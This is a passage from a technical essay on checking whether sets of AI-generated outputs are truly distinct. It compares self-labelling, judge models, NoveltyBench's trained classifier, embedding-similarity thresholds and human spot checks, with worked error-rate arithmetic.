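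Despite these weaknesses, self-certification has advantages. It needs no second model call, and a label adds only a few words to each item. The generator also has the request and its earlier items in context, and the results from Kirsten and colleagues suggest that this helps it avoid repeats. All ten of their models named more people with each of the three requests for variety than in independent samples. For a short list that the user will read anyway, labels may be the only check needed.

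The case for self-certification also gets stronger as models improve. The developer at Anthropic found that a separate evaluator caught meaningful faults throughout applications built by Claude Opus 4.5. With the newer Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, though it still helped with the hardest parts. The developer had also given the generator the evaluator's criteria, and even before any feedback, its first designs were better than those from a model without them. It therefore makes sense to tell the generating model what counts as different, even if nobody else will check its answers.

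Self-certification requires the generator to have the other outputs in context. If the teacher requests one problem in each of five separate conversations, the model has no basis for labeling a problem "unlike the other four". Repeats are likely across separate conversations. Deng and colleagues took the first fitness product from each of ten GPT-4o sessions and found that the ten ideas covered six different combinations of labels on average, compared with nine for ten people. Even if each session had correctly certified its own list, the combined lists would still have contained duplicates.

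The same problem can arise within one long conversation. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), researchers generated hundreds of product ideas with a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose context held roughly 80 of them. After that, the first ideas dropped out of the context and the model was liable to repeat them. The researchers had it compress the earlier ideas into short summaries, which they supplied before each new batch. Current models can hold far more text, but software for long tasks still often replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary. The model can then compare new items only with what the summary has kept. If the summary has reduced the first cake problem to "a fairness puzzle for two people", the model can't check whether a new cake problem is the same one.

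A user can get around this by keeping the full outputs and pasting them all into one conversation. If the conversation is new, the model that reads them is acting as a judge model, because it is no longer certifying its own work in the context where it wrote it.

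## A separate judge model

Some judge models match human judgments almost perfectly, while others get about one pair of answers in five wrong. Much of the gap seems to come from how precisely the question defines "different".

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's only information about the task is what the call contains, so whoever sets it up has to supply the original request, the criterion, the outputs and preferably some labelled examples. The request shows which similarities to expect. If the teacher had asked for five problems about sharing a cake, the cake in every problem would not be a sign of duplication.

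A judge model's verdict depends mostly on the criterion it is given. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed criterion for solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions count as the same if they differ only in the order of calculations, the names of variables, or whether they solve equations by elimination or substitution. They count as different if one uses coordinate geometry and the other vectors, or if one counts the wanted cases directly and the other subtracts the unwanted ones from the total.

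Even this criterion conflicts with another instruction in the same prompt. The prompt told the judge to assume that all solutions to a problem share a similar high-level strategy, then to call a pair different only if it reflects a completely distinct high-level choice. No pair could qualify if both instructions were taken literally. The judge still called many pairs different, so it evidently didn't apply both strictly. Testing a criterion on a few pairs already known to be the same or different can reveal such contradictions before anyone relies on the verdicts.

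Labelled examples show the judge which differences count. The teacher could give it the two cake problems, marked "same", and the flatmates and the sisters, marked "different". A general model can use a handful of such pairs in its instructions, while a classifier needs hundreds or thousands for training. The judge's input should leave out any statement by the generator that its outputs are distinct, since the judge is meant to test that claim.

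The judge can return a same-or-different verdict, a score, or a division of the list into groups. If it returns a score, someone has to choose the cutoff for counting a pair as duplicates. Asking the judge to name the feature that two duplicates share, such as "both ask for the cut that makes two pieces equal in value", also helps, because a person can check this against the two texts. Ju and colleagues required a written analysis before each rating.

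### Four ways to arrange the comparison

A judge can compare outputs two at a time or all at once. It can also assign each output to one of several known kinds, as the judge in Kirsten and colleagues' study did with proofs. A classifier trained on human labels usually compares pairs, but a grouping procedure can reduce the number of pairs it must compare.

| Arrangement | What the judge reads in one call | Verdicts for ten outputs | Main weakness |
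|---|---|---|---|
| Pair by pair | Two outputs | 45 | Small error rates add up over many pairs |
| Whole list in one pass | All ten outputs | 1 | The judge may overlook a pair |
| Sorting into known kinds | One output and the list of kinds | 10 | The list may lack the right kind |
| Trained classifier with grouping | Two outputs | 9 to 45 | The classifier inherits the views of whoever labelled its training pairs |

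Ju and colleagues used the one-pass arrangement to survey about 1,600 mathematics problems, each with at least ten solutions. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from 2025, read short summaries of all the solutions to a problem and decided whether the solutions used at least two different strategies. It found only one strategy for 58% of the problems.

They also tested how well this model could pick the two most different solutions from a full list. A separate call to Qwen3-14B then judged whether the chosen pair used different strategies, and it confirmed the model's choice for 44 of 100 problems. It confirmed 53 when a program compared every pair of solutions step by step and picked the one with the highest difference score, and 27 when the pair was picked at random.

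Ju and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs systematically is more reliable than picking from a list. That is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate the effect of reading pairs, because the program used embeddings of the steps instead of a judge's verdicts. The model reading the list could also answer that no pair was different enough, and they don't explain how they scored those answers. A fairer test would give one judge the same outputs, once in pairs and once as a list.

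### NoveltyBench and its trained classifier

NoveltyBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses a trained classifier. It contains 1,100 requests that people would answer in varied ways. The team wrote 100, including "Tell me a riddle" and "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and selected 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each request ten times in separate calls, and the benchmark counts how many of the ten answers are really different.

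The count uses functional equivalence. Two answers are different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly, it suggested "Silver Mist" in one answer and "Silvermist" in another. A program that compares strings would count two names, but a horse owner gains nothing from the second. The definition fits some requests less well. Someone who wants one roll of a die doesn't benefit from a second, so two rolls would count as equivalent even if they showed different numbers.

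To turn the definition into a verifier, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. The paper credits one team member with the annotation and reports no check by a second annotator, so the labels may largely reflect one person's judgement. The team used 1,000 pairs to train DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that is small by current standards and suited to classifying text, and kept 100 for testing. The trained model did better on the test pairs than word-overlap measures and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini trained on the same labels.

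The paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy, 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. The first is probably right, because both passages report an F1 score of 0.811, and only 79% is consistent with that score. F1 equals 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of true positives and e is the total number of errors. On 100 pairs, an accuracy of 79% means 21 errors, and F1 is 0.811 when c is 45. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no whole number for c gives 0.811. A test of 100 pairs is small, so 79% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 70% and 86%.

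The classifier scores each pair of answers, and a cut-off determines whether the two count as different. A version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection keeps the original cut-off of 0.102 but lets users change it. Changing it to reduce missed duplicates increases false alarms, and vice versa. A clause that relies on such a classifier therefore needs to specify both the classifier and the cut-off. With the original setting, a new run on GPT-4o mini in December 2025 found an average of 2.62 different answers out of ten, compared with 2.65 in the paper. The procedure is repeatable, but this doesn't show that the classifier is accurate, because it could have made the same mistakes in both runs.

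Comparing every pair would take 45 verdicts for ten answers. The benchmark usually needs fewer, because it builds groups as it goes:

1. The first answer starts the first group.
2. For each later answer, the program picks one member at random from each existing group, and the classifier compares the new answer with it.
3. The new answer joins the first group whose chosen member the classifier calls equivalent.
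4. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one.

The number of groups at the end is the number of different answers. Sorting ten answers takes nine comparisons if they are all equivalent and the full 45 if they are all different.

NoveltyBench has a second score that takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so each answer has 80% of the weight of the one before. A repeat adds nothing to the score. In a set of ten, a duplicate in second place therefore lowers the score about six times as much as an equally good one in tenth place. This weighting suits a user who may stop reading early, but not a teacher who needs all ten examples, for whom a late duplicate is as bad as an early one.

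The paper's results for 20 models are dated, since they cover systems from 2024 and early 2025. Most of those models produced fewer than four different answers out of ten, and the repetition has continued in later models. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to get eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, using the 100 requests they had written themselves. Rewording the request each time helped only slightly, as did a general instruction to give unique answers. When the models could see their earlier answers and were asked for a different one, all three produced about as much variety as eight members of the research team. This comparison favours the models, because each person gave one answer, while the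 models had their earlier answers to avoid repeating. Still, the result supports the previous section's evidence that a generator should see its earlier outputs, even if a separate judge will check them afterwards.

### Why the count can depend on the order

Grouping answers assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A judge's verdicts may not have this property.

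Suppose a generator writes three more problems for the teacher:

- **A:** Two sisters divide a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses.
- **B:** Two brothers divide a field. One draws the boundary and the other chooses.
- **C:** Two brothers divide a field. Each writes down a secret bid for it, and the higher bidder pays the other.

A judge may label A and B the same because they share the procedure, and B and C the same because they share the brothers and the field. It then labels A and C different because they share neither. Its labels don't show that it used two criteria, and grouping the answers by those labels gives inconsistent results.

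If B comes last, A and C have already started separate groups and B joins the first of them, so the count is two. In the other four of the six possible orders, B and one of its neighbours form a group before the third problem arrives. The program then picks one member of that group at random. If it picks B, the third problem joins the group and the count is one; otherwise the third problem starts a new group and the count is two. So the same three outputs and the same verdicts can give different totals.

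A stricter criterion, such as comparing only the procedure, can prevent this case. But functional equivalence may not be transitive even if the judge makes no mistakes. For a reader, answer B may add too little to A to count as different, and C too little to B, yet C may add enough to A.

Comparing all pairs removes the dependence on order, but the specification must still say which outputs to discard. In this example, the judge would report A and B as duplicates, and B and C. Removing B leaves two distinct problems, while removing the second problem in each reported pair leaves only A. The specification should either require the largest set that contains no reported pair or have the generator replace the output that appears in the most reported pairs.

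### A test with 100 labelled pairs

Ju and colleagues published the most informative figures on pair judgments when they checked their Qwen3-14B judge against people. Human annotators chose 100 pairs of solutions, 50 with the same underlying method and 50 with different methods. The judge read each problem, both solutions and the criterion described earlier.

| Human label | Judge: same | Judge: different |
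|---|---|---|
| Same method (50 pairs) | 37 | 13 |
| Different methods (50 pairs) | 9 | 41 |

The judge was right on 78 of the 100 pairs. It missed 26% of the duplicates and raised false alarms on 18% of the distinct pairs. Because each rate comes from only 50 pairs, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40% for missed duplicates and from 10% to 31% for false alarms. The annotators chose the pairs themselves, and if they preferred clear cases, the judge would do worse on ordinary ones.

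These rates change how to interpret the earlier comparison between picking from a list and comparing pairs. A judge that passes 26% of same-method pairs as different will report about 26% success even for a selection method that never finds a truly different pair. Random choice scored 27%. If the judge made errors at the tested rates throughout, about 2% of the random pairs were really different, compared with 32% of the pairs picked from the list and 48% of those picked by the program. Both selection methods still beat chance, but the raw scores overstate their success rates.

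The test set was half duplicates, and most real lists are not. Suppose that 10% of pairs are duplicates and that someone gives the judge 1,000 pairs:

- Of the 100 duplicate pairs, it correctly reports 74 and misses 26.
- Of the 900 distinct pairs, it wrongly reports 162 and passes 738.

The verifier therefore calls 236 pairs "same", and only 74 of these verdicts, or 31%, are right. If duplicates make up 1% of pairs instead of 10%, the share falls to about 4%. At the 10% rate, 97% of its "different" verdicts are right, but a verifier that called every pair "different" would be right 90% of the time.

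A "same" verdict from such a judge is a good enough reason to look at a pair, but only a weak reason to delete an output. The teacher could read the reported pairs herself in a few minutes. A system that automatically discarded one output from each pair would mostly discard good outputs.

### How pair errors add up over a set

Under a clause such as "no two alike", a single false alarm is enough to reject a good set. If errors on different pairs are independent, a fully distinct set of n outputs passes with probability (1 − f)ᵐ, where f is the false-alarm rate and m is the number of pairs. With f = 0.18, the results are:

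| Distinct outputs in the set | Pairs | Chance that the judge passes the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 14% |
| 10 | 45 | About 1 in 7,500 |

The judge's errors are probably not independent. If the judge misunderstands one output, it may reject several of the nine pairs that include that output. The false alarms then fall in fewer sets, and more sets pass. The figure for ten outputs is therefore probably too low, though the true chance can't exceed 82%, the chance that a single distinct pair passes. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, at the favourable end of the plausible range, a distinct set of ten would pass only about once in a hundred times if the errors were independent.

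A larger or newer model may make fewer errors than Qwen3-14B, but for a set of ten distinct answers to pass nine times out of ten, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% per pair, again assuming independent errors. Demonstrating such a rate would take nearly 1,300 pairs labelled as distinct, with no false alarms. All the tests in this section are much smaller.

Grouping avoids outright rejection but distorts the count. If a judge with Ju and colleagues' error rates, and with independent errors, grouped ten truly distinct outputs, it would find fewer than six groups on average. It would find slightly more than two, on average, in ten copies of one idea. The judge could still tell a varied set from a repetitive one, which may be enough to compare two generators over hundreds of requests. It couldn't reliably certify that a particular list contains ten different ideas.

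If a system regenerates outputs until a set passes the judge, an all-pairs rule may also make it discard many acceptable sets. Limiting the number of attempts prevents an endless loop, and a person can read the reported pairs when the system reaches the limit.

### Narrow questions and vague ones

Judges do much better when each question has a definite answer in the text. A GPT-5 judge matched human labels in all 100 of Kirsten and colleagues' test cases. It only had to name a person or a method of proof, so it never had to decide how different two answers must be to count as different.

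Sorting into kinds also limits how errors add up, because the judge makes only one decision per output. A judge that labels 100 test outputs perfectly could still have an error rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, it would get all ten labels right 74% of the time if errors were independent. The results are also transitive, because two outputs that share a label with a third must share it with each other.

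This works only if the kinds on the list have clear boundaries. A person's name is much less open to interpretation than Deng and colleagues' product categories, on which two models often disagreed. For her fair division problems, the teacher could have the judge record the procedure each one uses, such as cutting and choosing, bidding or taking turns, and mark anything else "other". She would then need to read the problems marked "other" herself, since two of them might still be alike.

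A judge can also be given no criterion. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed DQO, a training method that rewards a model for varied, high-quality answers. To measure the variety, they gave GPT-4o-mini answers from a DQO model and a baseline model, with a prompt that asked it to score each model's diversity from 0 to 1 but didn't define diversity.

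The judge's explanations show that it instead counted differences in detail and style. In a comparison of short stories, it gave the DQO model 0.8 and wrote that the variety was mainly in the characters' names and professions. On another task, it cited the DQO model's markdown-like formatting and humorous tone as variety. Under functional equivalence, a story with new names but the same plot doesn't count as different, and neither does an answer that changes only in tone or format. The DQO stories may well have differed in plot too, but a high score from this judge doesn't show that they did.

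Chen and colleagues checked the judge against people on 18 prompts. Participants read four answers from each model and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they considered the DQO answers more diverse. Both the people and the judge favoured DQO on 16 prompts. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation in the published numbers is only about 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship. With 18 prompts, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance.

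The two findings are compatible. DQO answers were more varied on nearly every prompt, so a judge that always favoured DQO would have matched people's preference on 17 of the 18. The correlation shows that the judge was poor at telling prompts with a large difference from those with a small one. On one prompt, it gave DQO 0.80 when people gave 0.51, which is close to no preference. The study therefore supports using the judge to rank two models overall, but offers little support for using it to decide whether a particular set of answers is varied enough, which is what a distinctness clause requires.

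The choice of judge matters too, even with a written rubric. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B rate the grammar, meaning and overall quality of generated texts, and turned the ratings into valid-or-invalid verdicts. These matched human labels 81% of the time, but GPT-5.4 agreed with Qwen in only 73% of cases. The test concerned validity, so it doesn't measure how often the two models would agree about duplicates. But changing the judge can change many verdicts under the same instructions, so a specification should name the model and version. Using a judge that is a different model from the generator may also reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own.

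### Swapping the two outputs

A judge model's verdict on whether two outputs are the same may change with the order in which it reads them, though order shouldn't matter. If it judges A and B the same but B and A different, at least one verdict is wrong. The user can discover this without any human labels by running the judge in both orders.

Chen and colleagues ran their model comparisons in both orders and averaged the scores. Averaging cancels a constant advantage for whichever model comes first, but it can hide how unstable the judge is. If a model scored 0.9 in first place and 0.5 in second, the average of 0.7 would look like a moderate score that the judge gave consistently. Reporting both scores would show that position affected the result more than the answers did.

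Same-or-different verdicts can't be usefully averaged, so the specification has to say what happens when the two orders disagree. If each verdict had the error rates from the 100-pair test and the errors were independent, reporting a duplicate only when both verdicts are "same" would cut false alarms from 18% to 3% but raise missed duplicates from 26% to 45%. Reporting one when either verdict is "same" would cut missed duplicates to 7% but raise false alarms to 33%. The real changes would be smaller, because a judge that misreads an output in one order will often misread it in the other.

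The first rule suits a system that deletes duplicates automatically, and the second suits one that passes them to a person who can dismiss false alarms. A third option is to accept matching verdicts and send the rest for review. Each option doubles the number of calls, from 45 to 90 for ten outputs. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often their judge changed its verdict after a swap, so users have to measure this on a sample of their own pairs. A judge that rarely changes its verdict can still be wrong, because one that treats every new character name as a new story will do so in both orders.

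## Embedding-similarity thresholds

A similarity score doesn't depend on which output comes first, so this verifier avoids the order problem that affects judge models. It also normally gives the same verdict every time for the same texts and settings. Its main weakness is that it measures shared words or closeness between embeddings, while most clauses are about shared ideas.

### Exact matches and shared words

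The simplest program reports two outputs as duplicates only if their text is identical, usually after converting both to lower case and removing extra spaces. It would miss the teacher's two cake problems because the names and one number differ.

A word-overlap check catches the cake problems. A common version, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The cake problems share 30 of 37 words, so their similarity is 0.81. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) uses this measure to compare the titles of research ideas.

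The method fails when similarity in wording doesn't match similarity in ideas. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" use different metaphors but share three of five distinct words, so they score 0.6. "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like a stream" use the same metaphor but share only "a" out of ten distinct words, so they score 0.1. Any threshold low enough to flag the second pair as duplicates would also flag the first. Measures of this kind did worse than the trained classifier on NoveltyBench's test pairs.

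Unusual wording is also weak evidence of a fresh idea. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues collected 7,542 judgements from 26 expert writers. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for new word sequences were not judged creative. The study measured novelty against training data, so it bears only indirectly on whether several outputs differ from one another.

### From two texts to a verdict

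An embedding check has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each output into an embedding, also called a vector. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers per text, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which *SPARK* (2026) uses, produces 4,096.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
3. It compares each score with the threshold.
4. It reports every pair above the threshold as a duplicate.

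For two vectors a and b with d numbers each, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d². Suppose an embedding model used only two numbers per text and gave three texts the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the first two texts score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the first and third score 15/25 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.8, the program marks the first two as duplicates and the first and third as distinct.

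*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length. Two long reports with the same opening could therefore get the same vector even if their conclusions differ. The software tool that the paper describes can split long texts into chunks and combine the chunks' embeddings.

### The average or the closest pair

"Similarity must stay below 0.8" can refer to the average over all pairs or to the most similar pair. Researchers often report the average, usually in the form of dissimilarity:

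D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose ten outputs include one pair of exact duplicates, with a similarity of 1.00, and the other 44 pairs each score 0.40. The average similarity is (1.00 + 44 × 0.40)/45, or about 0.41, compared with 0.40 without the duplicate. The set easily passes a maximum average similarity of 0.8, although the user has received only nine different outputs.

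| Measure for ten outputs | All 45 pairs at 0.40 | One exact duplicate pair, 44 pairs at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Highest similarity of any pair | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Average distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Vendi score | 6.5 | 5.9 |

As the set grows, a duplicate becomes harder to detect from the average pairwise similarity. Among 100 outputs, one duplicate pair would raise the average by about 0.0001. A clause that forbids duplicates should therefore set a limit for every pair, such as "no two outputs may score above 0.8".

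Average dissimilarity also has problems as a general measure of variety. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on series of five datasets in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. In each series, one aspect of diversity increased step by step, such as the number of Wikipedia topics that 10,000 sentences came from. A good measure had to rank the five datasets correctly. Several measures beat average dissimilarity. Its correlation with the correct ranking was about half as high on real text as on artificial data. The researchers advise against using it.

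Su and colleagues recommend two other ways to measure the number of topics. One is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, which falls from 0.60 to 0.48 in the table. Ranking large datasets differs from finding a duplicate among ten outputs, but looking at each item's closest match helps with both.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score converts the similarities into an "effective number" of different outputs. Ten identical outputs score 1, and ten outputs with zero similarity to one another score 10. Five copies of one text plus five of an unrelated text score 2.

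To calculate it, a program puts the similarities into a table with n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how evenly the outputs spread over independent directions among the embeddings. The score is:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

In the example with two groups of five, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the others are 0, so the score is exp(ln 2), which is 2.

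*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score to an average because it reflects how many distinct ideas a set contains. However, it isn't a literal count. Ten outputs with a pairwise similarity of 0.40 have a Vendi score of 6.5, even if every idea is different. At a similarity of 0.70, which was about typical for Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas, the Vendi score drops to 3.2.

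The Vendi score is more useful for comparing two sets of outputs than for judging one set alone. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the score's absolute value depends on the embedding model, so it uses the same model for every system it compares. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* recalculated its scores with five embedding models, and its main conclusions held. But a Vendi score doesn't show which outputs are duplicates, so a user who gets a low score still has to look at the pairs to find out what to replace.

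### Setting the threshold

A threshold should come from labelled pairs of outputs like those the verifier will check. Suppose that a team has labelled eight pairs and calculated their scores:

- The four duplicate pairs score 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74.
- The four distinct pairs score 0.83, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.55.

The team can then count the errors at each possible threshold.

| Threshold | Missed duplicates | False alarms |
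|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more duplicates through. No threshold gets all eight pairs right, because one distinct pair scores 0.83 and two duplicate pairs score lower. As with a judge model, automatic deletion calls for fewer false alarms than human review does, so it needs a higher threshold.

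The team would need hundreds of pairs and should keep some aside to test the chosen threshold, because error rates on the pairs used to choose it will usually understate the errors it will make on new pairs. The two outputs in each distinct pair should also answer the same request, because unrelated answers score so low that almost any threshold would seem to work. A threshold of 0.8 would have wrongly flagged at least one in five of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas as too similar.

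### How one study arrived at 0.8

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. The prompts listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. A program then embedded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and treated any pair with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. Removing the duplicates left only about 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 per topic.

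Si and colleagues say they based the threshold on "manual inspection". Looking at examples is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't estimate either error rate. They also published a few ideas with their nearest neighbours, and one of these pairs is just above the threshold and another is just below it.

"Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" have an embedding similarity of 0.81, so the program counts them as duplicates. Both break a question into smaller and smaller parts, ask for the model's confidence in each, and combine the results. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" score 0.77, so they pass as distinct. Both have a model consider several answers at once, give each a weight, and derive its uncertainty from the spread, but one uses imaginary experts and the other a series of "measurement" prompts. Someone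 who wanted different core ideas might well count both pairs as duplicates.

The 5% figure is also a poor estimate of how many ideas were really different. False alarms add up over many comparisons, as they do with a judge model. If the program wrongly matched 1% of pairs of distinct ideas, with independent errors, a new idea compared with 200 ideas already kept would have a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of being kept. The ideas shared a topic and a fixed template with headings such as "Motivation" and "Experiment Plan", which may also have raised their similarity scores. But the quantum pair suggests that the program also missed some duplicates, so the true share could be lower or higher than 5%.

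### Pairs that embeddings get wrong

Embeddings often recognise the same idea in new words, which is their main advantage over word overlap, but they can miss it when the style also changes. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, took two teachers' comments with low similarity scores and rewrote them in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity rose by between 17% and 82%, depending on the embedding model. An 82% increase would move a pair from 0.45 to 0.82, past a threshold of 0.8. The scores of two judge models changed by only 2% and 5%. The test used a single pair of comments, so the percentages may not apply to other texts.

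Embedding thresholds can mistake opposite claims for duplicates when the claims use similar words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have high cosine similarity. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. If a user asks for arguments on both sides of a debate, a program may therefore reject "homework improves results" and "homework does not improve results" as duplicates.

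An old method can also reappear on a new topic. Take these two problems:

- Two sisters share a cake. One cuts it, and the other chooses a piece.
- Two business partners separate. One names a price for half the firm, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price.

A problem about cake and a problem about business can both rely on one person setting the terms and the other choosing, which gives the first person a reason to be fair. A teacher who wants different methods would count them as duplicates, while one who wants different settings would accept both. An embedding model may place them far apart because their topics differ, whichever the teacher wants. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) favors new settings in its scoring guide for research ideas, giving a reworded idea no credit for novelty but counting a known idea in a new context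 as clearly different. A similarity threshold can't specify which differences count, because the score combines topic, method and wording in one number.

### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

The embedding model determines which features count towards similarity. For example, Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model trained to represent meaning and another trained to represent writing style.

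| Measure | Human essays, meaning | AI essays, meaning | Human essays, style | AI essays, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between essays | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The two collections look almost equally varied in meaning, but the human essays are much more varied in style. A user who wants ten essays in different voices would therefore need the style comparison, while one who wants ten different arguments would need the comparison of meaning.

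Even the first comparison doesn't show that the AI essays contained as many different arguments. The collections covered the same topics, and differences between topics probably account for much of the distance between essays. A model could repeat one essay for each topic and still produce a collection with a wide range of meanings. Testing for repeated arguments would require comparing essays on the same topic.

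The case study also shows how much a threshold depends on the embedding model. If the study used the usual cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), two AI essays have an average similarity of 0.18 with the first model and 0.91 with the second. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore pass a typical pair as different with the first model and reject it as too similar with the second.

Embedding models built for the same purpose can also give different results. In the benchmark by Su and colleagues, average dissimilarity detected an increase in the number of topics poorly when computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but reasonably well with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Anyone who changes the embedding model should therefore set the threshold again on labelled pairs.

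### Comparison with experts

Nam and colleagues ran the most direct test of these measures against human judgements of ideas. They gave experienced teachers three comments about the same piece of student work and asked which was most different in content. Ten teachers completed 640 of these tasks using comments that assessed pupils' mathematical reasoning, and seven teachers completed 458 using feedback on essays.

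The study compared 36 automated methods with the experts' choices. It used the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities, which ranges from 0, when they match, to 1. BLEU, one of the methods, counts shared sequences of up to four words. Topic models describe each text as a mixture of topics.

| Method | Distance from experts, mathematical reasoning | Distance from experts, essay feedback |
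|---|---|---|
| Guessing with equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (GPT-2 XL) | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| Judge model (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge came closest to the experts on both sets, by 11–18% according to the paper. The two embedding models in the table were hardly better than guessing. Both are old, and the study's other embedding models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

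The scoring method also puts embeddings at a disadvantage. The judge chose the odd comment directly, five times per task, and could pick the same one every time. An embedding model only gives each pair a similarity score, and Nam and colleagues converted these scores into probabilities. Suppose comments A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.7 with each. The formula gives C a 39% chance of being the odd one out and the others 30% each. If all the experts chose C, the distance would be 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.65 for guessing, even though the embeddings ranked C correctly. Counting how often each method ranks the experts' choice first would be a fairer comparison.

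Other results from the study are still reason for caution about embeddings. On the mathematics comments, embedding similarity scores did not correlate significantly with those from the judge, the topic model or BLEU, so the choice of method could change which comments a user judged to be alike.

The judge, GPT-4.1, also often disagreed with the experts. On the mathematics comments, it matched their majority choice in 71% of the tasks they found easy and 44% of those they found difficult, while random guessing would achieve 33%. It did worse when scoring pairs than when choosing among three comments. A distinctness clause usually requires judgements about pairs, so the results in the table may overstate how well the judge would apply one.

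### When measures disagree about the same outputs

Different measures can give opposite results on whether outputs have become more or less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions and reason. Each version wrote 16 stories for every prompt.

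| Measure of the stories | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of words and phrases | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Average embedding dissimilarity | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 6.9 | About 2.6 |

The stories became much more diverse by word variety, while both embedding measures fell by more than 60%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model expresses similar content in more varied language. This is plausible, but a more uniform style could also have brought the embeddings closer together, as it did with the teachers' comments.

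They also used a classifier that detects whether one text contradicts another. After training, the stories still contradicted each other often enough that the researchers considered them logically distinct. This doesn't show that the plots differed, because the classifier may find a contradiction if the hero lives in a village in one story and a city in the other, even when the same events happen in both stories.

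None of these measures separates plot from other features. For a similar problem, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to label each story by eight attributes, including location, genre and narrative structure, and then calculates how much the labels vary.

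## Human spot checks

A person who reads two stories can usually tell whether they share a plot, even if the names, the village and the tone have changed. Few people will do this for every pair in a large set. In a spot check, a checker looks for duplicates in a sample, and the user draws a conclusion about the whole set. The strength of that conclusion depends on how the sample was chosen and how many duplicates the checker missed.

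### What the checker receives

The checker needs the sampled outputs and the same supporting material that a judge model gets, including a few labelled pairs. Borderline pairs make the best examples, because people rarely need help with the obvious ones.

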